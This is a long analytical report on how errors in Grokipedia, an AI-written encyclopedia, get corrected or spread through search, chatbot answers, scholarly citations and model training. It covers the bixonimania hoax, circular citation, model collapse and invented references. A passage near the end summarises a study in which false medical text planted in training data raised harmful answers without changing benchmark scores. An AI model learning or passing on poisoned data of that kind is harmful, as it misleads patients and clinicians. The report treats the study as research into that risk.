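A single model has an advantage over volunteers when the same mistake appears in many entries. Suppose a unit error affects 10,000 drug entries, each with ten readers a day. If the publisher finds the pattern and has the model fix every entry within a day, readers will see the error about 100,000 more times. If volunteers fix 200 entries a day, the work will take 50 days and readers will see the error about 2.5 million more times. Wikipedia's editors can use bots for simple repairs, but they need approval to run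 one, and a bot that replaces text can't take the context of each sentence into account as a language model can.

The same power can undo corrections. When Grok redrafts an entry, it may find the bad source that caused the original error and repeat the claim. If 100,000 errors have been corrected and a rewrite brings back 2% of them, 2,000 false claims return at once, and the people who reported them may never find out. This is only a possibility, since nobody has counted how many old errors, if any, the March rewrite restored. Software developers deal with a similar problem by keeping a test for every bug they have fixed and running all the tests before each release. An encyclopedia could keep a permanent list of the false claims it has corrected and hold back any new draft that repeats one.

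Wikipedia's errors can return too, because any editor can add a false claim back. But the correction stays in the public history, and if it was disputed, the talk page usually explains it. Grokipedia also has a public log for each entry, but since March the logs have shown many past decisions incorrectly.

The freeze shows a second weakness of central control. One company's decision, or one fault in its software, stopped corrections on nearly six million pages at once. Wikipedia's volunteers are very unlikely to all stop together, since almost a million people edit it each year, according to CJR. On Grokipedia, 13 people made 42.6% of the human suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's sample, so its supply of corrections also depends on a few enthusiasts.

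Wikipedia's advantage is smaller on neglected pages. Volunteers can fix obscure entries, but many go years without a real improvement. A model that regularly rechecked every entry would probably do better there, provided it had good sources and the company kept it running. For popular and disputed entries, the evidence so far favours Wikipedia, because corrections take effect immediately and everyone can see who made them.

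### Human review for high-stakes entries

A publisher could combine the two by having people check only the changes that could do serious harm. If 5% of the suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's sample concerned medicines, accusations or other high-stakes matters, that would be about 11,300 suggestions over six months. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly two people working full time. The sample doesn't cover every entry on the site and the 5% is a guess, but even ten times as much work would be a small expense for a company of xAI's size. Checking all the high-stakes entries once, before anyone complains, would take more work. If there are 60,000 of them and each takes an hour, it would take 30 working years.

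Review also takes time. If a correction waits two days on a page with 1,000 readers a day, the error is read 2,000 more times. Under a rule like Wikipedia's for living people, the model could remove a badly sourced accusation immediately, and a person could decide later whether to restore it. A person would have to approve new accusations and new drug doses before they appeared. The main danger is that politicians and companies would use complaints to remove true criticism, so automatic removal should apply only where the entry's sources don't support the claim.

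Since 2008, German Wikipedia has normally hidden a newcomer's edit from ordinary readers until an experienced editor has looked at it. This check is mainly for obvious vandalism and wouldn't catch a subtle error in a dose. A reviewer of medical changes would need to know the subject, or at least compare the dose with an official leaflet.

English Wikipedia bars AI from most of its writing. In August 2025 its editors adopted a policy that allows the quick deletion of articles that appear to come from a language model without proper human review. Typical signs are references to works that don't exist and leftover remarks from a chatbot to its user. In March 2026 the editors prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use one to copyedit their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

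The reason for the ban is largely practical. A model can write a plausible article in seconds, and a volunteer may need hours to check it, so a few careless contributors could use up the time of many careful ones. The ban is hard to enforce because editors can't easily recognize good AI text, and it excludes some useful articles, such as gene articles like WikiCrow's. But the ban concerns the text of articles, so editors still seem free to use a model to look for errors and then make the corrections themselves. That may be the most valuable use of AI for an encyclopedia that already has good articles on most high-stakes subjects.

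### What a person harmed by a false entry can do

Someone who finds a false accusation in an entry about them is usually better off requesting a correction before suing, because a lawsuit takes months or years and more people see the accusation in the meantime. During Grokipedia's freeze, the normal way to request a correction didn't work.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from liability for what other people post on it, so John Seigenthaler could have sued the author of the hoax about him but probably not Wikipedia. Grokipedia's publisher has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model writes the text. The claim is harder to judge for passages that Grok copied unchanged from Wikipedia, because other people wrote those.

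Even if the publisher lacks that protection, the person still has to prove defamation. An American public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A private person usually has to show only carelessness. Both tests were designed for human writers, and it is unclear what it means for a company to "know" that one sentence among billions is false. A company that has received a written complaint would find it much harder to plead ignorance if a later rewrite repeated the claim.

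In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in 2025 against Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The only person known to have read the claim was a journalist, who soon established that it was false. The court noted that OpenAI warned users about mistakes, and found that Walters had not shown that the company was at fault or that he was harmed. A lawsuit over a false encyclopedia entry could be stronger, because anyone can read the entry and it may be presented as checked. Gildersleve noted in 2025 that Grokipedia's entries had a badge describing them as fact-checked by Grok.

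Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had conflated him with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. In 2024 a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use, so the court never decided whether the merged description was defamatory. People who create an account to request a correction therefore have reason to read the terms first.

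Time limits on defamation suits are a particular problem for obscure entries. Most American states allow one to three years to sue, and for publicly available material the period usually starts on the day of publication, even if the victim hasn't seen it. A private person could discover a false entry only after the right to sue has expired. A substantial rewrite of the passage may count as a new publication and restart the period.

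Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can also demand that an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them, without having to prove that the error harmed them. The organisation normally has a month to respond. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint under the regulation's accuracy rules on behalf of a Norwegian man, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. Countries can make exceptions for journalism and other forms of expression, so a publisher might argue that its encyclopedia is exempt.

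The law gives much less help to a reader who follows a wrong medical statement. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. An American appeals court held that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to check its accuracy. The European Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2021 on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. It held that inaccurate advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product, though national law may still allow a claim for negligence. A company whose own model wrote an entry couldn't argue that it had no part in writing it, but an injured reader would probably still have to prove that the company had been careless.

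## Whether errors spread into search, AI answers and citations

Correcting an entry does nothing for people who picked up the mistake somewhere else. An error can leave an encyclopedia through a search engine, a chatbot's answer or an article whose author copied it. It spreads in four stages:

1. A search engine indexes the entry, which means that it stores a copy and can show the page in its results.
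2. An AI system or a human writer cites the entry.
3. The AI system or writer repeats a false claim from it.
4. The claim keeps circulating after the publisher corrects the entry.

An error can stop at any stage, so evidence that it reached one stage doesn't show that it reached the next. Google can index an entry that no chatbot cites, and a chatbot can cite an entry for a correct date without repeating its false claims. The last stage, whether an error remains after the entry is corrected, depends on the route the claim took. If a chatbot fetches the live page for each answer, the next person to ask gets the corrected version. If it works from a search engine's stored copy, the correction arrives only when the search engine next visits the page. If another website has copied the claim, correcting the entry doesn't change the copy.

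### Grokipedia in Google results

Google sent Grokipedia 19 clicks in all of November 2025. By February 2026, the site had nearly 911,000 indexed pages and 1.16 million monthly visits from search, according to estimates that the marketing firm Stan Ventures took from search data. Other estimates put the January peak as high as 3.2 million clicks. SISTRIX's *Google vs. AI Content*, written during the rise, treated the site as a test of Google's policy of judging pages by quality, whether or not AI wrote them.

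Even then, Google's index held only about one in six of Grokipedia's 5.6 million entries, so errors in the rest had not reached the first stage, at least on that search engine.

Grokipedia's visibility in Google search began to fall in late January. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* reported on 10 February that two independent trackers showed a fast drop, and that Wikipedia's article on Grokipedia could outrank Grokipedia's own site in searches for its name. *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes a further drop around Google's March update. By April, estimated search traffic was below 210,000 visits a month, more than 80% down from February. It has since recovered, then fallen sharply again between August and September.

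Search Engine Roundtable considers this a common pattern for sites that publish AI text in bulk: they rise quickly in search, then fall as Google's systems adjust. Neither the earlier high ranking nor the drop is evidence of how accurate the entries are. The drop reduces exposure, but perhaps by less than it seems. Similarweb estimated that the site had 6.7 million visits from all sources in June. If that and the April search figure are both roughly right, Google search was bringing only about 3% of the site's visits.

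### Grokipedia in AI answers

DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, which found about 25 million citations of Wikipedia in AI systems' answers and about 356,000 of Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* reports that Wikipedia has five times as many pages, so the ratio per page is about 14 to 1. The totals appear to come from Ahrefs' own database of answers, so the ratios are more informative than the totals.

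AI systems cite Grokipedia much more often than its popularity would suggest. Ahrefs estimated that Wikipedia gets 1,615 times as much traffic as Grokipedia. Relative to traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as they cited Wikipedia. Counting only visits to Grokipedia's pages would therefore miss much of its influence.

Ahrefs found that most citations of Grokipedia came from ChatGPT and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, with far fewer from Copilot and Gemini. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results, rarely cited Grokipedia. Ahrefs attributes this to the summaries relying heavily on pages that already rank well, which most Grokipedia pages didn't. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia less than the Google systems did, but it did not cite Grokipedia less.

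When Grokipedia fell in Google's search results, its citations in ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews fell at the same time. Peec AI, a company that tracks AI citations for clients, argues that the drop in Google caused the others, because ChatGPT also finds pages through Google. This is plausible for Google's own products but less certain for ChatGPT, since OpenAI could have acted separately after bad publicity in the same weeks. EMARKETER's *AI citations leave top search rankings behind as YouTube gains influence* reports that 28.3% of the 1,000 pages ChatGPT cites most have no visibility in Google's results, so ChatGPT can cite a page that does poorly in Google. If Peec AI is right, a search engine's decision about one site can limit the spread of its errors through several companies' products at once, or increase it, as in January.

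### The questions that drew on it

In January 2026 The Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then the model behind ChatGPT, just over a dozen questions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times. It did so on narrow subjects, such as Iran's political institutions, the Basij (an Iranian paramilitary force) and who owns certain foundations, but not on the HIV epidemic or the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The Verge reported the same month that Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI products were also using Grokipedia, mainly for obscure or very specific questions. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Anthropic's Claude used it too.

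The nine citations can't be used to calculate a rate, because journalists chose the questions and one answer can contain several citations. But the pattern makes sense, because there are thousands of good pages about HIV, while there may be only five about who owns an Iranian foundation. A long Grokipedia entry that closely matches the question's wording will often be one of those five.

Grokipedia could have a small share of citations overall but a large one on subjects where few other sources exist, and overall counts wouldn't show it. If obscure questions produced 5% of Wikipedia's 25 million citations and nearly all of Grokipedia's 356,000, Wikipedia's lead on those questions would be about 3.5 to 1 instead of 70 to 1. These proportions are invented, and Ahrefs' figures aren't broken down this way.

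In these few tests, ChatGPT answered questions about HIV without citing Grokipedia, which is partly reassuring because the site's entry on "HIV/AIDS skepticism" is among its most dangerous. Private people and rare diseases lack this protection because few other sources cover them, and an AI-written encyclopedia is also more likely to be wrong about them.

There is at least one reported case of the third stage. Richard Evans, a British historian and expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving, had found several false statements in Grokipedia's entry about himself. Asked about Evans, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia and repeated already discredited claims. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes the same test. It is unclear whether Grok had corrected the entry by then, so the case is not evidence about the fourth stage.

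A second example is weaker because it doesn't involve a known error. ChatGPT made stronger allegations than Wikipedia does about the Iranian government's links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell. The allegations may be false, or Wikipedia may be cautious or out of date. The example still shows that Grokipedia's version of a disputed subject can appear in ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 several times since. Newer models may choose sources better, but there seems to be no published repeat of the test.

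### An invented eye disease

The clearest evidence that chatbots will repeat a false claim from a bad source comes from an experiment that did not involve an encyclopedia. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eyelid skin condition called bixonimania and published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) about it. She describes the project in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

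The team made the preprints easy to recognise as fakes. The second, *Bixonimania*, by the equally fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), describes an experiment on "fifty made-up individuals". The lead author's full name means roughly "lying loser". The paper lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder, and the wavelengths it gives for "blue" light actually run from green to red. It also cites two papers from 2023 with "bixonimania" in the title, a year before the team published the word.

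Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was blaming it on too much blue light. Some of these answers came when people asked about bixonimania by name, and others when they asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström gave a chatbot only symptoms in her own tests, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. The false claim appeared most readily when nothing competed with it, as Grokipedia did in The Guardian's tests.

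Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how training data shapes a model's answers. The April answers are probably better evidence about web search than about training data, because they came within weeks of the first blog post and a new model normally takes months to train and release.

People repeated the claim too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence of its discussion describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites a reference for it. The study's measurements don't depend on that sentence, but anyone who now looked up the disease would find it in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström says this made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is fairly likely, but she gives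 no before-and-after figures.

The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, 23 months after posting it and three days after *Nature* reported the hoax. Futurism notes that ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* described the disease as probably made up, but an answer a few days later described it as real. After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began to give correct answers. The publicity may have contributed more to this than the withdrawals did, because a search for the disease's name now finds articles about the hoax, including one on Wikipedia. When a subject has little other coverage, adding an accurate page may work better than removing a false one.

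The experiment makes it plausible that one false encyclopedia entry on a subject nobody else covers could end up in chatbots' answers, but it can't show how often that happens. The team planted a claim about a word with no other meaning, so any search for the word led to their pages. Most false claims in an encyclopedia are about real people and things, and a search would usually find some accurate pages about them too. The 2024 chatbots were also much weaker than today's.

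### Circular citation

A false claim becomes harder to remove once it seems to have an independent source. In circular citation, the source got the claim from the entry in the first place:

1. Someone adds a false claim to an entry without a source.
2. A journalist reads the entry and uses the claim without saying where it came from.
3. An editor looks for a source, finds the journalist's article and cites it in the entry.
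4. Anyone who now doubts the claim finds a footnote to a respectable publication.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as "a Brazilian aardvark". It was a private joke, because he had mistaken coatis for aardvarks on holiday. British newspapers picked up the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited a 2010 *Telegraph* piece that used it. Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014. By then people had begun to use the name, so the claim was partly true.

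A checker can detect a loop like this by comparing dates. If the claim was in the entry before it was in any outside source, the outside sources probably aren't independent. Wikipedia's full history makes this fairly easy. On Grokipedia, a checker would have to rely on archived copies and an edit log that has been unreliable since March.

AI writing could make every step faster. The coati joke took about two years, with a person carrying out each step. Bixonimania reached chatbots about a month after it appeared in a blog post, and its first known appearance in a journal came after eight months. An AI system that searches the web as it writes can also carry out the third step itself, by finding and citing a page that repeats its own earlier text.

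An error could also return to Grokipedia as a citation without passing through an outside publication. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia sometimes cites shared conversations with the Grok chatbot. If Grok answers a user's question from a Grokipedia entry, and the entry later cites that conversation, the entry is indirectly citing itself. None of those citations is known to have completed such a loop, and no complete case seems to have been documented for any AI-written encyclopedia. A publisher could prevent this kind of loop by refusing to cite chatbots' answers, and could reduce other kinds by refusing any source that first appeared after the claim did. Any loops in Grokipedia must have paused during the freeze, when entries couldn't take in new sources.

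### Invented references in scholarly papers

Scholarly papers provide the best data on how AI errors enter the written record and stay there. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that don't exist. They searched two large publication databases for each title and used a language model to set aside references to things like websites. They then cleaned up badly extracted titles, searched again, and finally tried Google Scholar.

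Some real references always fail such a search, which led to the false 17% figure that İlter withdrew. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rates over time instead of judging individual references. They used the share of references they couldn't trace before language models came into wide use as the normal failure rate, and counted only the later excess above it.

| Papers | Excess untraceable references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
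|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The share of untraceable references was steady until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from the middle of 2024. The projected excess for all of 2025 is 146,932 references. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample, so the overall figure depends heavily on that sample being typical.

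The method assumes that the normal failure rate would have stayed the same without AI. More references to very new or obscure work could make that assumption false. But fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more untraceable references, as one would expect if language models were the main cause.

These references were mostly spread a few to a paper, but in İlter's much smaller audit, most of the fabrications were in two papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

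Moderation and peer review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't normally audit reference lists. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints containing untraceable references with the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Reviewers and editors had presumably read most of these papers closely, but few people look up every reference.

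Repeated citations can also make an invented reference look real. Google Scholar creates records for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these records for works that don't exist. An author who looks up a suspicious reference may find such a record and conclude that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues themselves accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. They would therefore have counted an invented reference as real if it had spread widely enough, which is one reason to think their estimates are too low.

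None of the invented references came from Grokipedia, because the data end in August 2025 and the site opened that October. Authors most likely got them directly from chatbots they had asked for sources or writing help. The study is good evidence that invented material can survive from draft to publication, but not that errors in an encyclopedia do.

Grokipedia's entry on Savage described two magazine and newspaper articles that don't exist. If a historian cited one of them in future, a search like Zhao and colleagues' would flag the reference but wouldn't show whether it came from the entry or a chatbot. To trace it to the entry, someone would have to find the same invented title in an older copy.

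An inherited error would more often be a false statement with a real source attached, which is much harder to count. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, divide wrong citations of real papers into nine kinds, such as a changed number, a reversed finding or a result stretched beyond what the paper tested. They cite a 2015 review by Jergas, from before language models were widely used, which estimated that 25.4% of citations in medical journals misreported their source, 11.9% of them seriously. With a background rate that high, even several thousand errors copied from an AI-written encyclopedia would be too few to notice in the totals.

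AI answers have a similar problem with web links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested more than 50,000 web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. These addresses had probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell below 1%. Dead links are easy to fix because software can test an address without understanding the page, but the same test would pass a working link to a Grokipedia entry that contains a false claim.

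### Following known errors

Nobody appears to have taken known errors in an encyclopedia and followed each one through the four stages, which researchers would have to do to find out how far the errors spread.

The choice of errors matters most. A suitable error is a specific false detail that appeared in the entry before it appeared anywhere else, such as a prize the person never won. Errors that have been in the news are now of little use. Adair, for example, has published an article about the award that Grokipedia invented for him, so a chatbot can now find the correction as easily as the mistake. Experts would have to find new errors by checking entries, and keep the results private until the study ended.

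A random sample of false claims would shrink too quickly. Suppose researchers start with 1,000 false claims and one entry in six is in Google's index, which leaves about 160. If AI systems cite a tenth of those entries when asked about the subject, 16 remain. If they repeat the false claim in half of those cases, eight remain, and if a quarter of these survive correction, only two are left for the last stage. All these rates except the one in six are guesses, but the problem would be much the same with others. Researchers would do better to choose entries already in the index, ask AI systems directly about the false detail, and keep a separate random sample to estimate how often errors reach each stage.

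The study would also need a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues' study did. Different models often make the same mistake independently, so a chatbot that gives the same wrong birthplace as Grokipedia may not have got it from there. Researchers could ask the same model each question with web search turned off. If it gives the wrong birthplace 5% of the time without search and 40% with it, the extra 35 points are probably due to pages it found, and the citations would show which ones.

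For the fourth stage, they could split the repeated claims at random, request corrections to one half immediately and to the other half a month later, and keep asking the same questions every week. With 100 claims in each half, a drop in repetition from 60% to 40% would be too large to attribute to chance. Asking five AI systems 200 questions ten times a week for eight weeks would produce 80,000 answers and cost $4,000 at five cents each, but finding the errors would cost more.

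Human writers copy errors more slowly, so the researchers would also have to search news articles and papers for the same details over a year or more. Tracing a claim from a preprint to the published version, as Zhao and colleagues did with references, would show whether editors catch it. The delayed half could include only harmless mistakes, such as a wrong middle name or an imaginary minor prize. Those may not spread as far as a scandal, so the results would probably understate how far the most damaging errors spread.

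## Whether errors enter the training of later models

Unlike an error that a chatbot finds through live search, one that a model learned in training stays in the model until the developer retrains or replaces it, even if the original page is long gone. But a false claim on a web page has to get through five steps before a model learns it:

1. A crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves pages, copies the page.
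2. Filters discard pages that look like junk.
3. Other software removes duplicates.
4. The developer gives each source a weight, which sets how often the model reads it.
5. The model trains on the text.

### Where an error drops out or multiplies

Many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes about one crawl a month, each with more than two billion pages. The archive covers only part of the web. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), the crawler prioritises domains that other sites often link to, so it is more likely to save pages from a famous site than from an obscure one.

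The filters mostly check form. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately faulty code passed one public set of filters almost as often as ordinary code. They also found that machine-made junk had reached Common Crawl and, in one case, a published training set. Such filters would not distinguish a neatly written drug entry with a wrong dose from one with the right dose.

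Removing duplicates from training data should eliminate many of the Grokipedia entries that copy Wikipedia almost word for word, so an error in both may appear only once. Entries that Grok rewrote are different enough to be kept. The Grokipedia text that remains is therefore mostly text Grok changed, which is also where any new errors are.

Removing duplicates can also discard corrections. A corrected entry may differ from the old version by only one sentence, so software that compares different months' crawls may treat the two as duplicates and keep the uncorrected one. If the developer removes duplicates only within each crawl, both versions stay, but an error that lasted through Grokipedia's five-month freeze could appear in five crawls before the correction appears in one.

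Weighting, or how often developers sample each source during training, has the largest effect, and it has long favoured encyclopedias. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that training passed over Wikipedia 3.4 times but over the Common Crawl text less than once on average, because OpenAI sampled more often from sources it considered better. *GLaM* (2021) reports that Wikipedia supplied about 0.2% of the text available for Google's GLaM model but 6% of the text used in training.

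Newer models still give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes switching mainly to such high-quality sources for the last 40% of training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the open model OLMo 2 used Wikipedia in its main training and again in a later stage with a smaller, better selection of text. Developers do this because good text is limited, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) cites evidence that training on it several times can be better than adding poor text. That dataset's developers trained their model on its smaller sources six times, on the assumption that they were good.

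These weights multiply Wikipedia's mistakes as well as its facts. They don't automatically apply to Grokipedia, because developers choose Wikipedia by name, while Grokipedia would normally be collected as ordinary web pages. But GLaM's filter was trained to give higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites, so a page that imitates Wikipedia would probably score well on a similar filter. The score can determine whether a page is used and how often. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mix that repeated the top-rated web pages several times and left out the medium-rated ones.

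A model trained on a false claim may not learn it. Models often get facts wrong when the training text mentions them only once, and they are presumably just as bad at recalling falsehoods that appear only once. They are much more likely to learn an error that many pages repeat.

### How rare facts disappear

Models can also lose true facts when they learn from other models' writing. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare things. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original text and varies much less.

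The simplest version needs no errors at all. Suppose a model writes 10,000 statements and the next model learns only from those. If a particular fact has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each statement, the probability that it never appears is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So there is a 37% chance that the fact is missing from the second model's training data. In that case, the second model can't pass it on to the third, and the fact can return only from outside data. If each new model copies the frequencies in its sample perfectly and writes another 10,000 statements, there is an 84% chance that the fact is gone after ten rounds. A fact ten times as common is almost certain to remain after the first round but has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten.

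Real models also copy imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia text. They then trained a new copy on that model's output, and repeated this for several generations. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with more text about churches, though it was not very accurate. The ninth generation continued the passage with text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round of training, the models degraded only slightly.

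Le (2026) measured the loss of rare words more directly in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. The experiment started with the text of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and used a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The table shows what share of the rare words in the first generation's text remained in the training text after 12 generations.

| What each new generation learned from | Rare words left |
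|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All text from every earlier generation | 100% |

A calculation based only on sampling luck, like the one above, predicted the results in the first four rows to within three percentage points throughout the experiment. In later generations, OPT-125m kept more of the rare words than that calculation predicted. It still had 59% of them after ten generations trained only on their predecessors' output, probably because every generation started from the same original model, which had already learned many of them.

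### When human text stays in the mix

The main reply is that nobody trains models this way. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that existing text stays on the internet after a model finishes training. AI text accumulates alongside human text, and developers can use both. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that adding AI text to the original data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it.

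*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It argues that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and AI-written data unless the AI-written share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about the word "collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers say a model has collapsed if it is at all worse than one trained on real data, and others only if its errors grow without limit. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

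Newer results suggest that each side's claim holds only under certain conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping the earlier data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse badly even when that data is kept. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the research as finding that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. These results come from mathematical models and small experiments, so they are only a rough guide to a system trained on trillions of words.

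Schaeffer and colleagues argue convincingly that a catastrophe is unlikely. In the simplest mathematical model, with a realistic amount of text, developers could train trillions of models before total collapse. But Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare information, and say nobody knows how much or how quickly. Most of the reassuring proofs concern average error, which could barely change while a model loses information about thousands of minor chemists.

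Keeping human text also helps less if AI text greatly outnumbers it. Suppose the human text stays online alongside nine times as much AI text, none of which mentions the fact from the earlier example. The fact's share falls from 1 in 10,000 statements to 1 in 100,000. A developer who still draws 10,000 statements will miss it 90% of the time. Drawing 100,000 brings the risk back to 37%.

An AI-written encyclopedia could also help later models learn facts that are rarely mentioned elsewhere. WikiCrow's articles on neglected genes, if accurate, would give a later model more chances to learn facts that now appear in only a few papers. The danger therefore depends less on the total amount of AI text than on whether that text covers obscure subjects and gets them right.

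Copying also preserves outdated facts. Le tested this with 2,000 invented people, each of whom lived in one of 50 cities and could move between model generations. Each new model was trained on 30% current text and 70% output from the previous model. When 40% of the people moved each generation, the model placed 8% of the people in a city they had already left. This rose to 21% if each model started from the previous model's weights instead of the same base model. With only current text, the rate was at most 3%.

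### Learning a specific false claim

Model collapse mainly explains why a model would lose information about the right dose of a rare drug. Learning a wrong dose is a separate problem that can happen in a single generation of training.

In the best-known medical experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues put false medical text into a widely used training dataset and trained models on the result. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful responses rose by 4.8% when the false text was only 0.001% of the data. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the increase.

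Grokipedia could plausibly supply a similar amount of false text. If its six million entries average 2,000 words, they contain about 16 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), equal to about 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. If 1% of the encyclopedia's text were false, the false text would make up about 0.001% of a training set that size. The average length and the 1% are guesses.

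The comparison probably overstates the danger. All the false text in the experiment was about medicine, while Grokipedia's errors are spread over millions of subjects and mostly don't support one another. The researchers also measured harm with prompts designed to draw out bad answers. The experiment would more closely match a case where a model makes the same dosing mistake in every drug entry, since the next model would be trained on that mistake many times.

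### Tracing a nonsense phrase

Researchers usually can't tell where a model learned a wrong date, because it could have found the date on many pages or guessed it. A nonsensical phrase is easier to trace. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell et al., 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice. Two papers from the 1950s had "vegetative" in one column and "electron" in the next, and the software that digitised them read across the columns. The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar had 22 papers containing the phrase.

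To find out which models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied it, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it several years later. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

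This is good evidence that one error can get through every step and persist across several generations of models. The route is partly inferred, since OpenAI hasn't published the full training data of its later models. The prompts also came from the papers in which the mistake arose, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see it. AI didn't create the error. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before many people wrote papers with AI, so it must have learned the phrase from bad scans or human mistakes. AI writing tools may have helped spread it since.

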